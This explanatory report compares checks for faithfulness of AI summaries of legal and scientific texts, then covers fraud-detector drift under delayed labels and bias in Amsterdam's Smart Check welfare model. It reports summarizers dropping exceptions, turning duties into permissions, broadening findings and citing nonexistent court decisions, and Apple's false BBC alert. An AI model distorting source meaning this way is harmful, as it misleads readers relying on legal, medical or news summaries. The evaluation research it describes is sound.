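A clause has many acceptable summaries, so the test oracle problem applies here too. Teams often fall back on text-similarity scores. The most common, ROUGE, counts the words or runs of words that two texts share. The faulty rewrite keeps 14 of the original's 17 words and 10 of its 16 pairs of neighbouring words. A faithful rewrite might be "Unless harm is improbable, the supplier must notify the customer of the breach within 72 hours." It keeps only 13 words and 6 pairs, so it would get a lower ROUGE score.

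Embedding similarity is meant to handle paraphrases better. It compares lists of numbers that represent the texts, and texts with similar content usually get similar lists. But *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that the similarity mostly reflects the topic and largely ignores negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) about funding for Fulbright scholars, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. The faulty rewrite of the supplier's clause would probably also score close to the maximum.

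An entailment model estimates whether one statement follows from another. A supplier who must report every breach except the probably harmless ones must also report the probably harmful ones, so the faulty rewrite follows from the original. A check that tests only whether the source supports the summary could therefore pass it. The original doesn't follow from the rewrite, so a check in both directions ought to catch the error.

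Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, measured how strongly each kind of check reacts to changes like these. The test set has 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes, in French, each with one small edit that alters its legal force. Some edits replace "must" with "may", swap the insurer and the insured, or multiply an amount by ten. Each check scored every sentence against itself, against its edited version and against an unrelated sentence. The reaction to the edit is then:

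(identical score − edited score) / (identical score − unrelated score)

A check that gave the edited sentence the same mark as the original would score 0%, and one that gave it the same mark as an unrelated sentence would score 100%. One grader's average marks out of ten were 10.00 for the original, 6.69 for the edited sentence and 1.06 for an unrelated one. The edit therefore lowered its mark by 3.31 points, which is 37% of the 8.94-point drop for an unrelated sentence.

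| Check | Reaction to the legal edit |
|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 67% |
| Entailment from original to rewrite only | 42% |
| Grader | 37% |
| Shared words | 8% |
| Embedding similarity, of whole sentences or word by word | 2% to 4% |
| Difference in length | 1% |

General similarity measures also did poorly on the damaged documents in DELEGATE-52. They are nearly useless for detecting this fault, because a threshold strict enough to catch a changed "must" would reject almost every accurate paraphrase.

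Entailment may have scored higher partly because its training data was full of negations and opposites like the ones in the test. Baral didn't test faithful paraphrases, so the result doesn't show how often entailment would reject a good summary. It might do so fairly often, since the model's average probability that a sentence follows from itself was only 0.78.

The grader's reaction depended heavily on its instructions. Its original scale deducted one point per error, so a clause whose meaning was reversed could lose little more than one with a minor slip. In a further comparison, a bare instruction without the error categories raised the reaction from 42% to 69%. The grader also gave much lower scores when a duty became a permission (4.72 out of ten) than when a permission became a duty (8.02), though both errors change the legal meaning.

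The check that best matches expert ratings can still miss changes in legal meaning. Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 insurance clauses, and five law students rated how well each version preserved the legal meaning. When Baral reanalysed the ratings, the difference in length between the original and simplified clauses correlated with them more strongly (0.64) than any embedding or entailment score did (at most 0.48). The students deducted points for omissions, and a text with omissions is usually shorter. A team that chose its check by correlation would therefore choose length, which hardly changes when "must" becomes "may".

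### Invention, omission and altered force

A summary can add something that isn't in the source, leave something out, or change the strength or scope of what it keeps. Studies of real legal documents mostly measure additions and omissions, and omissions seem to be more common.

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarizing 100 American civil rights cases, some longer than several novels. It compared their summaries with ones by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. About 67% of the details in summaries by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' versions, but those summaries contained only 55% of the details the experts had included. For ten of the 12 models, the first percentage was at least ten points higher than the second. The 33% of Gemini's details that didn't match weren't all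 invented, since a true fact that the expert left out also counts against the model.

Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but between 0 and 0.12 on the three settlement items. Settlement terms appeared in only eight of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the documents. An average over all the items would largely hide this weakness, although a client may care most about the settlement.

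Privacy policies are closer to the retailer's documents. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) examined 368 chatbot answers about such policies and found problems in 60. Twelve answers ignored or omitted relevant information, and five contained made-up information. Another 12 repeated the policy's marketing language and added reassuring conclusions. One of the five answers with made-up information was potentially harmful because it recommended a service that complied less well with privacy rules.

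Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, come closer to measuring altered meaning. They trained a small language model to write the short statements of principle that accompany judgments of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. They tested two versions, one of them trained on data with labels on legal terms such as statutes and court decisions. Their baseline was LexRank, a program that copies two sentences from the judgment. Five legal professionals compared the model's output for 60 judgments with the official versions, with three readers for each judgment.

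| Share of summaries | LexRank | Model | Model with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct language | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| No error in legal reasoning | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| At least three quarters of the legal points | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Every legal point | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| BERTScore | 0.6458 | 0.6724 | 0.6746 |

BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, rose by only about 0.002 between the two versions of the model, even though the share of summaries that included most of the legal points rose by ten percentage points. The model also replaced fixed legal terms with everyday synonyms and cited court decisions that don't exist.

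Copying sentences word for word didn't prevent errors either. Steffes and colleagues assume that both copied sentences were correct in their original context but became misleading when placed side by side. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a legal error, so the error rates are rough. The model had only seven billion parameters, so a leading model would probably do better.

There are examples of summarizers changing the legal force of a text, but hardly any figures on how often this happens. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (Dewri, 2025) describes how simplification can turn "might" into "will" or drop an exception. In one example, when asked about the privacy policy of the engineering association IEEE, GPT-4o said users could opt out of data collection. The policy lets users correct their data and unsubscribe from messages, but doesn't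 mention opting out of collection.

GPT-4o also left out the exceptions in European law when it answered that IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data. The exceptions appeared when Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question. The model evidently had the information but left it out of a short answer. Conditions and exceptions are easy to leave out because a sentence is still grammatical without them, and usually easier to read.

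### Why readers miss the errors

Readers can't judge a summary's accuracy by its fluency. In the German study, more than nine in ten of the model's summaries used correct language, but only one in ten was complete. The faulty version of the supplier's clause also has fewer negatives than the original, so a reader may well find it clearer.

Omissions are particularly hard to see without the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The study's own best graders caught 25% to 37%. Models can also miss larger errors. In an example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a model accepted a summary that said South Korea's Supreme Court had upheld a lower court's reasoning, when the Supreme Court had rejected it.

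People with legal training disagree about whether a summary is faithful, even with both texts in front of them. Beauchemin and colleagues report that pairs of law students gave a clause the same rating only 26% of the time. Baral calculates that the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart on a ten-point scale for 63% of the clauses. The students saw each clause without the rest of the contract, which probably made agreement harder. A single reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a summary is faithful.

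### The same fault in summaries of science

The best figures on altered scope come from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

- It drops the limits on who or what the finding applies to, so a result about certain patients becomes a claim about a treatment in general.
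- It moves the finding from the past tense to the present, so "was associated with" becomes "is associated with".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

One article, for example, reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". As Peters and Chin-Yee point out, that implies much broader effectiveness and safety than the article did. A contract summary that drops an exception similarly makes a term seem broader than it is.

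Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries did, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Asked to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

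Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may reward models for answers that sound confident and widely applicable, but they didn't test this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

Human experts did better than the models at summarizing medical articles. Four of the tested systems summarized 100 full articles that *NEJM Journal Watch* had also covered, and their odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times those of the journal's writers.

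The standard is strict, since moving from "did not" to "does not" is often harmless, and the study didn't assess whether the broader claims were true. That strictness suits legal text better than science, because a reader of a contract needs to know what the parties agreed, even if a broader rule would be sensible. Companies have since replaced all the models in the table, so the rates may no longer hold, but the result for the accuracy instruction is a reason to test a prompt before relying on it.

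### Apple's news alerts

Apple released a summarizer that condensed notifications from news apps on recent iPhones and displayed the result under the news organization's own logo. Some readers received a false alert, apparently from the BBC, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself.

According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained in December 2024. Apple responded in January 2025 by promising to make the role of AI clearer, then suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps after more criticism. The feature had also garbled headlines from Sky News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. These are only the errors that people noticed and reported, so they don't show how often the summaries were wrong.

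The Mangione alert got wrong who did what to whom. Automatic checks are bad at catching this kind of error. In Baral's experiment, swapping the insurer and the insured produced an average reaction of 3.5% across 13 checks, compared with 24% for changing "must" to "may".

Apple brought the summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a warning in red on the setup screen: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." A reader who follows that advice has to open the article, which removes most of the benefit of a summary.

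### Comparing the texts clause by clause

A more suitable check extracts the legally important parts of each text and compares them one at a time. For the supplier's clause, the result would look like this:

| Part | Original | Rewrite | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Supplier | Supplier | Yes |
| Action | Notify the customer | Notify the customer | Yes |
| Force | Duty | Recommendation | No |
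| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | Yes |
| When it applies | Every breach, except where harm is unlikely | Only where harm is likely | No |

Ordinary code can compare the deadlines and the force. A language model or a person still has to compare the conditions, but the 14 unchanged words no longer make the difference hard to see.

Some graders already use parts of this method. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) checks summaries of financial texts for ten kinds of error, including flipped negations, dropped qualifiers and overgeneralisation. It runs GPT-4.1 twice and flags a summary if either run finds an error. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system that explains bills to the public, uses a model to check each factual claim against the passages cited for it. The legal force, numbers, dates, scope, conditions and exceptions must all match. It also rejects any claim that a bill lacks some safeguard if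 the only evidence is an excerpt, because the safeguard might be elsewhere in the bill.

Checking each claim in a summary can be fairly accurate. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language medical summaries, a grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But this method checks only the claims that appear in the summary, so it can't find a legal duty that the summary leaves out. To find omissions, the team has to list the duties in the source and look for each one in the summary.

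Dou and colleagues measured both steps on court cases. Their graders extracted the items on the checklist and then classified each pair of single values as equal, as different, or as one containing the other. The last category matters for cases like the supplier's clause, where one condition covers only part of the other. The five models they tried got 57% to 74% of these comparisons right. For items with several values, such as a list of court rulings, the models scored between 0.80 and 0.85 out of 1.

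Extraction was also imperfect. GPT-5 scored 72 out of 100 when extracting the items from finished summaries, but the best method scored only 47 when extracting them from the original case documents. Extracting items from a two-page returns policy should be much easier than from a court record of several hundred thousand words, though nobody in these studies tested such a short document.

The check also takes a lot of computation when documents are long. The best method on the original documents was to ask GPT-4.1 about each of the 26 items separately, so a case of 100,000 tokens required processing about 2.6 million. An agent that searched the documents used 36% fewer tokens and scored slightly lower, at 43.5. A fixed checklist also omits facts its designers didn't anticipate. In 78% of the cases, the expert's summary included facts that weren't on the list, 6.8 on average.

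Human review costs more per clause but is affordable for a short document. Beauchemin and colleagues budgeted $5,000 for annotation, or about $17 per clause for five student raters. Each student could spend up to five minutes on a clause. At that pace, one lawyer could compare a 20-clause policy with its summary in under two hours.

The retailer could use the automatic comparison to decide which clauses a lawyer reads first. Baral recommends this kind of triage and warns against letting an automatic score decide whether a simplified clause is safe to publish. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to witness testimony, flagging possible omissions and unsupported claims for a human to check. The lawyer should also read a random sample of the clauses that the comparison passed, to see how many changed duties it missed.

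## Why do fraud detectors start missing fraud after release?

A fraud detector can get worse even when its code and settings stay the same, because the payments it checks keep changing and stop resembling those in its held-out test set.

### Three kinds of drift

Let X be what the detector knows about a payment, such as the amount, shop, time and country. Let Y be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is genuine. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, distinguish three changes that can follow a release:

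- The inputs, P(X), change but their meaning doesn't, which is covariate shift. In December, for example, customers spend more and try shops they have never used before.
- The fraud rate, P(Y), changes. Criminals buy a batch of stolen card numbers and use them in the usual way, so fraud rises from 0.5% to 1% of payments.
- The signs of fraud, P(Y|X), change. Thieves switch from phones to groceries, so an ordinary £40 grocery order is now more likely to be fraud. This is concept drift.

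A change in the fraud rate can make an unchanged detector look worse. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. If 1% of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, it flags 800 frauds and 990 genuine payments. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then 45%. If the fraud rate halves, it flags 400 frauds and 995 genuine payments, and precision drops to 29%.

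*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) recommends tracking recall, the share of fraud that a detector catches, and specificity, the share of genuine payments that it lets through. In its simulation, the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.85 to 0.36, while recall and specificity changed by less than 0.01.

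Strictly speaking, a change in the fraud rate also changes P(Y|X). By Bayes' rule:

odds that a payment is fraud = overall odds of fraud × P(X | fraud) / P(X | genuine)

If the overall odds of fraud double but fraud looks the same as before, each payment's odds of being fraud also double, and the ranking from most to least suspicious stays the same. A new tactic changes what fraud looks like, so the detector's ranking becomes wrong.

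Fraudsters cause this third change on purpose. When a payment is blocked, they learn what to avoid, so they try variations and repeat whatever gets through. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which criminals corrupt data that a bank will later use for training. Successful evasion makes fraud resemble genuine payments, so P(X) also looks normal.

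### Why a random split flatters the detector

Suppose a bank has a year of labelled payments, and a new fraud tactic appeared in October. A random split puts some examples of the tactic in the training set and some in the test set, so the detector is tested on a tactic it has already learned. In production, it would have had no examples to learn from when the tactic first appeared. A random split can also put payments from the same stolen card in both sets, which makes the test even easier.

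The bank can avoid this by splitting the data by time, training the detector on the earlier months and testing it on the later ones. To imitate a real release, it should also leave a gap between the two periods, because at the end of September it would not yet have known which of the summer's payments were fraudulent. Before looking at the test period, it should choose the score at which the detector blocks a payment. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that setting such thresholds on the final test data gives a detector information it would not have had before release.

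*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) measured the difference for detectors of power-grid attacks, using F1 scores averaged over the classes.

| Model | Shuffled data | Time-ordered data |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that also sees the four previous time windows | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Neural network that sees one window | 0.91 | 0.86 |
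| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The model that scored highest on shuffled data had the largest drop in score, and gradient boosting overtook it. A team that relied on the shuffled test would have overestimated every model's performance and chosen the wrong model.

A single split by time can also mislead. Eight time-ordered splits of the power-grid data gave scores from 0.77 to 0.97, with lower scores for the later splits. Time-ordered tests also often train on less data, which by itself lowers the score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) controls for this by comparing them with random tests that use equally small training sets. It concludes that random splits are adequate for typical datasets with no real time structure. Payment data does have time structure, so this conclusion doesn't cover it.

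Fraud detectors can perform much worse on later transactions. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a detector's average precision was 0.925 on validation data and 0.537 on a later test period. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fraud above genuine transactions. Fraud was rarer in the later period, which lowers average precision by itself, so new behaviour explains only part of the fall.

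### Labels that arrive late or never

The usual label for card fraud is a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that this can't happen until the cardholder notices the payment and disputes it. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay at one to six months. Fixing the detector takes even longer because banks run their own QA and manual checks before they release a new version.

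Some labels arrive much sooner than others. A customer soon notices a £900 laptop but may overlook a £6 subscription for months, so the first labels overrepresent obvious fraud. If a dashboard counts each payment as genuine until someone disputes it, every fraud the detector misses is first recorded as a correct decision.

Customers can withdraw money from a deposited cheque before it clears. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes business deposits at the Royal Bank of Canada, where the funds are available on the next business day. A domestic cheque takes up to five business days to clear, and a foreign one takes up to 30 days.

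The bank also never finds out whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent, so the detector's decisions determine which payments get a label. This problem is known as selective labels. In one dataset that Sethi and colleagues used, the card issuer had declined about half of all payments.

A bank can estimate how many of its blocked payments were fraud by letting a few through at random. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 payments and the bank approves a random 100 of them anyway. If 40 turn out to be fraud, about 400 of the 1,000 probably were. If customers also dispute 100 payments that the detector had approved, its recall (the share of fraud it flags) is about 400 / (400 + 100), or 80%. A dashboard that counted only the labelled frauds would show recall of 40 / (40 + 100), or 29%.

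The bank had to let 40 frauds through to learn this. It could limit the losses by approving only small payments, but then it wouldn't learn about larger ones.

Prati and de Faria instead fill in missing labels with the model's own probabilities, which they first adjust using the labels that have arrived. They tested this method on several real datasets, including one of 284,807 card payments with simulated blocking. The method recovered the true recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision. It needs some flagged payments to go through, because otherwise nobody can check whether the probabilities for those payments are right.

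### How a dashboard falls 90 days behind

Suppose a detector catches 80% of fraud. A new tactic then appears and grows steadily for 90 days until it makes up 30% of all fraud, and the detector catches only 20% of it. True recall on day 90 is:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

The bank's dashboard uses labels that are 90 days old.

| Day | New tactic's share of fraud | True recall | Recall on the dashboard |
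|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 30 | 10% | 74% | 80% |
| 60 | 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 90 | 30% | 62% | 80% |
| 120 | 30% | 62% | 74% |
| 180 | 30% | 62% | 62% |

If the bank investigates whenever recall drops below 75%, it should start after 25 days, but the dashboard doesn't show recall below 75% until day 115. With 100 attempted frauds a day, the detector misses about 810 more frauds in the first 90 days than it would have without the new tactic.

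Retraining on day 90 would not help. The newest complete labels are from day 0, so the training data contains no examples of the new tactic.

Real detectors can get worse at least this fast. Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard trained two detectors, one for payments and one for accounts, on two months of data from large card issuers. They then tracked both for six months without retraining them. Between the first and sixth month, the share of fraud caught, measured by value, fell by 55.6% for payments and 32.4% for accounts. False alarms rose by 201% for payments and 173% for accounts.

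These figures come from the company's private data, and they measure how fast the detectors decayed, not how fast fraudsters changed tactics. Seasonal shopping and other changes in the inputs also contributed to the decay. Xu and colleagues also describe fraudsters as continuously adapting but don't give a rate.

### Monitoring without labels

Some drift detectors track the error rate. DDM compares the current rate with the lowest recorded so far, and ADWIN tests for a significant difference between older and newer results. Both respond to actual mistakes, but they need labels, so they would be as late as the dashboard.

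Banks therefore also monitor proxies that need no labels. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts payments into categories and compares each category's share with its share in an earlier period:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

According to Solozobov, a common rule treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change. If fraud makes up 0.5% of payments in the example above, the new tactic accounts for 0.15% of payments at its peak. If those payments fall into a category that used to hold 2% of all payments, the category's share rises to 2.15% and the PSI is about 0.0001. An alarm sensitive enough to catch this would go off constantly, while harmless Christmas shopping might well push the PSI above 0.2.

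Solozobov tested proxies on 590,540 real online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, from a public dataset covering 182 days. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then altered the later data in known ways. The proxies tracked the model's inputs, scores and uncertainty over five later 30-day periods.

| Change he made | Periods in which the proxies reacted |
|---|---|
| Noise in three of the inputs | 5 of 5 |
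| Noise in the inputs and changed fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Changed fraud labels only | 0 of 5 |

The last result was inevitable, because the proxies received the same data with or without the changed labels. But it shows that a monitor's perfect record on input drift is no evidence that it would notice a well-disguised tactic. The two perfect scores also came from a lenient test. Solozobov counted a reaction if the monitoring score differed from its value on an unaltered copy of the same period, and a real bank has no such copy.

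Confidence-based estimates use the detector's own scores. If the detector is well calibrated, 90% of the payments that it scores at 0.9 are fraudulent. A bank can then estimate recall without labels:

estimated recall = sum of scores of flagged payments / sum of scores of all payments

Estimating recall from the detector's own scores tends to give too high a figure under concept drift. In the earlier example, the detector catches 620 of every 1,000 frauds on day 90 and misses 140 that use old tactics and 240 that use the new one. Suppose its scores are still right except for those 240, which it scores at 0.01 because they look like ordinary grocery orders. They add only 2.4 to the estimated number of frauds, so the estimated recall is 620 / (620 + 140 + 2.4), or 81%, while the true recall is 62%.

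Evasion pushes the estimate too high because the new frauds succeed by getting low scores, and the method treats a low score as evidence that a payment is genuine. Other kinds of drift can push the estimate down. Recalibrating the scores would help only once labels for the new tactic arrive.

Sethi and colleagues tried to predict the detector's mistakes directly. Their system, PRODEM, adds a second, more complex model that learns from past payments when the detector tends to be wrong. About two thirds of the errors it predicted were real, and it found about two thirds of all the detector's errors. It raised an alert in the fourth month on both datasets, while the other methods they tried took until the fifth or sixth.

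A warning one or two months earlier could prevent large losses, but PRODEM's estimates of the damage were rough. It estimated a 34.1% fall in the value of fraud caught when the true fall was 55.6%, and a 51.3% fall when the true one was 32.4%. The published formula for this estimate also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a bank doesn't know until the labels arrive. Sethi and colleagues don't explain what would replace that total.

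The experiment also gave PRODEM complete labels for the month just before monitoring began. A bank that waits up to six months for labels would have to start with an incomplete set. Because PRODEM learns from past mistakes, both models could miss a tactic that resembles none of those mistakes.

Another option is to look for unusual payments, whether or not they resemble known fraud. ChequeMark combines a conventional fraud model with one that detects unusual activity and one that examines links between accounts. In a test with deliberately shifted data, its F1 score was 83.77%, compared with 82.77% for the conventional model alone. The data was synthetic, and Xu and colleagues used test-set scores to set each model's weight, so even this small gain may be overstated.

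### Retrain, alert or roll back

A bank that suspects drift can retrain the detector, or it can alert its staff and keep the current version running. If the retrained version performs worse, the bank can roll back to the previous one.

Retraining is a mistake if faulty data is causing the errors. Suppose a supplier's software update starts sending amounts in pence instead of pounds. A £40 order arrives as 4,000, the inputs shift and errors rise, much as they would in real drift. A detector retrained on this data learns that 4,000 is a normal amount for groceries, and makes errors again when the supplier fixes the software.

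The framework that Sadeghian and colleagues published in November 2026 retrains the model only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels for the training period have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions is not met, the framework alerts a person.

A retrained model then goes through a staged release, handling 20% of cases at first and later all of them, with the old model on standby. The framework switches back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, or if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer. It also switches back if the inputs look corrupted, for example because a value has frozen or too many fields are blank.

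The researchers ran the framework on 13 streams of data about electricity prices, insects, flights, weather, forests and poker hands, but none about fraud. They had altered five of the streams to add drift or corruption. They predicted that the framework would beat every simpler policy, but it didn't. When one retraining counted as equal to one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a schedule or at every alarm.

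The framework did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat all three simple policies (retraining on a schedule, retraining at every alarm, and never retraining), but only when one retraining cost at least 41 to 237 times as much as an error, depending on the stream. It also retrained less often before the real change arrived. On one stream with a sudden change, it retrained 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times when retraining at every alarm.

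The safeguards could also make results worse. When retraining required few resources, removing the staged release, and therefore the option to roll back, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trial had rejected many new models that would have helped.

The input checks caught 99.9% of obviously corrupted records, but only 0.5% of records the researchers had subtly corrupted to evade them. On the subtly corrupted stream, the framework rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs. It still finished about 26,000 points behind the policy of retraining at every alarm. The stream contained about 539,000 flights, and each correct prediction earned one point.

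A bank would have to change the framework before using it. The experiments treated all errors as equally costly, but a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment rarely cost the same. The framework also compares a detector's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer, which doesn't work for fraud. When 1% of payments are fraudulent, the detector in the first example, which caught 80% of fraud and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine payments, is right about 98.8% of the time. Approving every payment is right 99% of the time, so the framework would reject a useful detector.

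Label delay is an even bigger obstacle. In the experiments, labels arrived 800 cases late. One of the Mastercard datasets has over three million payments a month, so a 90-day delay there would be about nine million cases. The framework also waits for labels three times, once before retraining and once in each stage of the release. With a 90-day delay, these waits alone would take 270 days, and by then the fraudsters may have changed tactics again.

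The bank can shorten the wait by checking recent payments whenever it gets an alert. Solozobov suggests verifying a sample faster when proxies disagree. In the 90-day example, 10,000 randomly chosen payments would include about 10 missed frauds before the new tactic appeared and about 19 on day 90. Contacting that many cardholders is expensive, but about 12 of the 19 frauds would use the new tactic, which may be enough for an investigator to see what they have in common.

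## Why do biased and offensive outputs appear only after release?

Some users deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave, much as fraudsters probe a fraud detector. Biased outputs also reach ordinary users who asked for nothing unusual but whom the tests didn't represent. Testing with a more typical mix of users helps only this second group, because people who want a bad output will look for whatever the tests left out.

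Offensive outputs are also much easier to notice than biased ones. Anyone can see that a racist message is offensive, but bias in decisions usually shows up only when somebody compares many of them. If the retailer's bot asks 5% of customers with English names and 10% of those with Turkish names for extra proof of identity, each request looks reasonable by itself, so a tester who reads the transcripts one at a time will find nothing wrong.

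### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent years trying to avoid this kind of bias in Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) attributes the city's caution to a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for child benefit fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

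Caseworkers in Amsterdam decided which applications to send to an investigator, and Smart Check was meant to take over that screening. Investigators can demand bank records and visit an applicant's home, yet more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate.

The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace and explain.

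Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, learned from 3,400 past investigations. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the model with the city's help, and its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in the training data. The labels recorded the judgment of city staff, so the model could learn any prejudice they had. More than half of the training cases were also labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

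### Which kind of fairness?

The city had to decide what to measure before it could test for bias. The table shows the results for the first version of the model on four common measures. A flag is wrong if the application didn't need investigating.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
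| False discovery rate | What share of the group's flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group gets a wrong flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of people with nothing to investigate gets a wrong flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears biased against Dutch applicants under the false discovery rate, and against all other applicants under the other three measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

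Equalizing one measure can widen the gap on another. Suppose the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7% without changing the correct flags. Then 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, so the gap in false discovery rates would grow from about 6 percentage points to 12. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

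The measures conflict because the groups differ in the share of cases that need investigating, which the figures in the table imply was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. With a difference like that, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure. The 60% also depends on the judgment of city staff, and if they judged foreigners more harshly, none of the four measures would reveal it.

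### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Specialists then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Nationality was not an input to the model, so other characteristics must have acted as stand-ins for it.

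The city also ran the test on its own caseworkers, which organizations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team tried to fix the model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

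The repair dealt only with nationality. The bias against men remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide discrimination against migrant women, much as the retailer's overall pass rate hid its failures on gift returns.

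The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but an advisory council that included welfare recipients wanted it stopped. The council argued that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### What the live pilot found

The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

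Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra flags to the model's threshold, which would have been easy to raise. The model flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56, and that was too low for applications from the public because problem cases were much rarer among them than in the training data.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have fitted the older applications too closely, or the mix of applicants may have changed. Some of it could also be chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is about 22% more women than men, but a model with no bias would produce a gap at least as large about 15% of the time.

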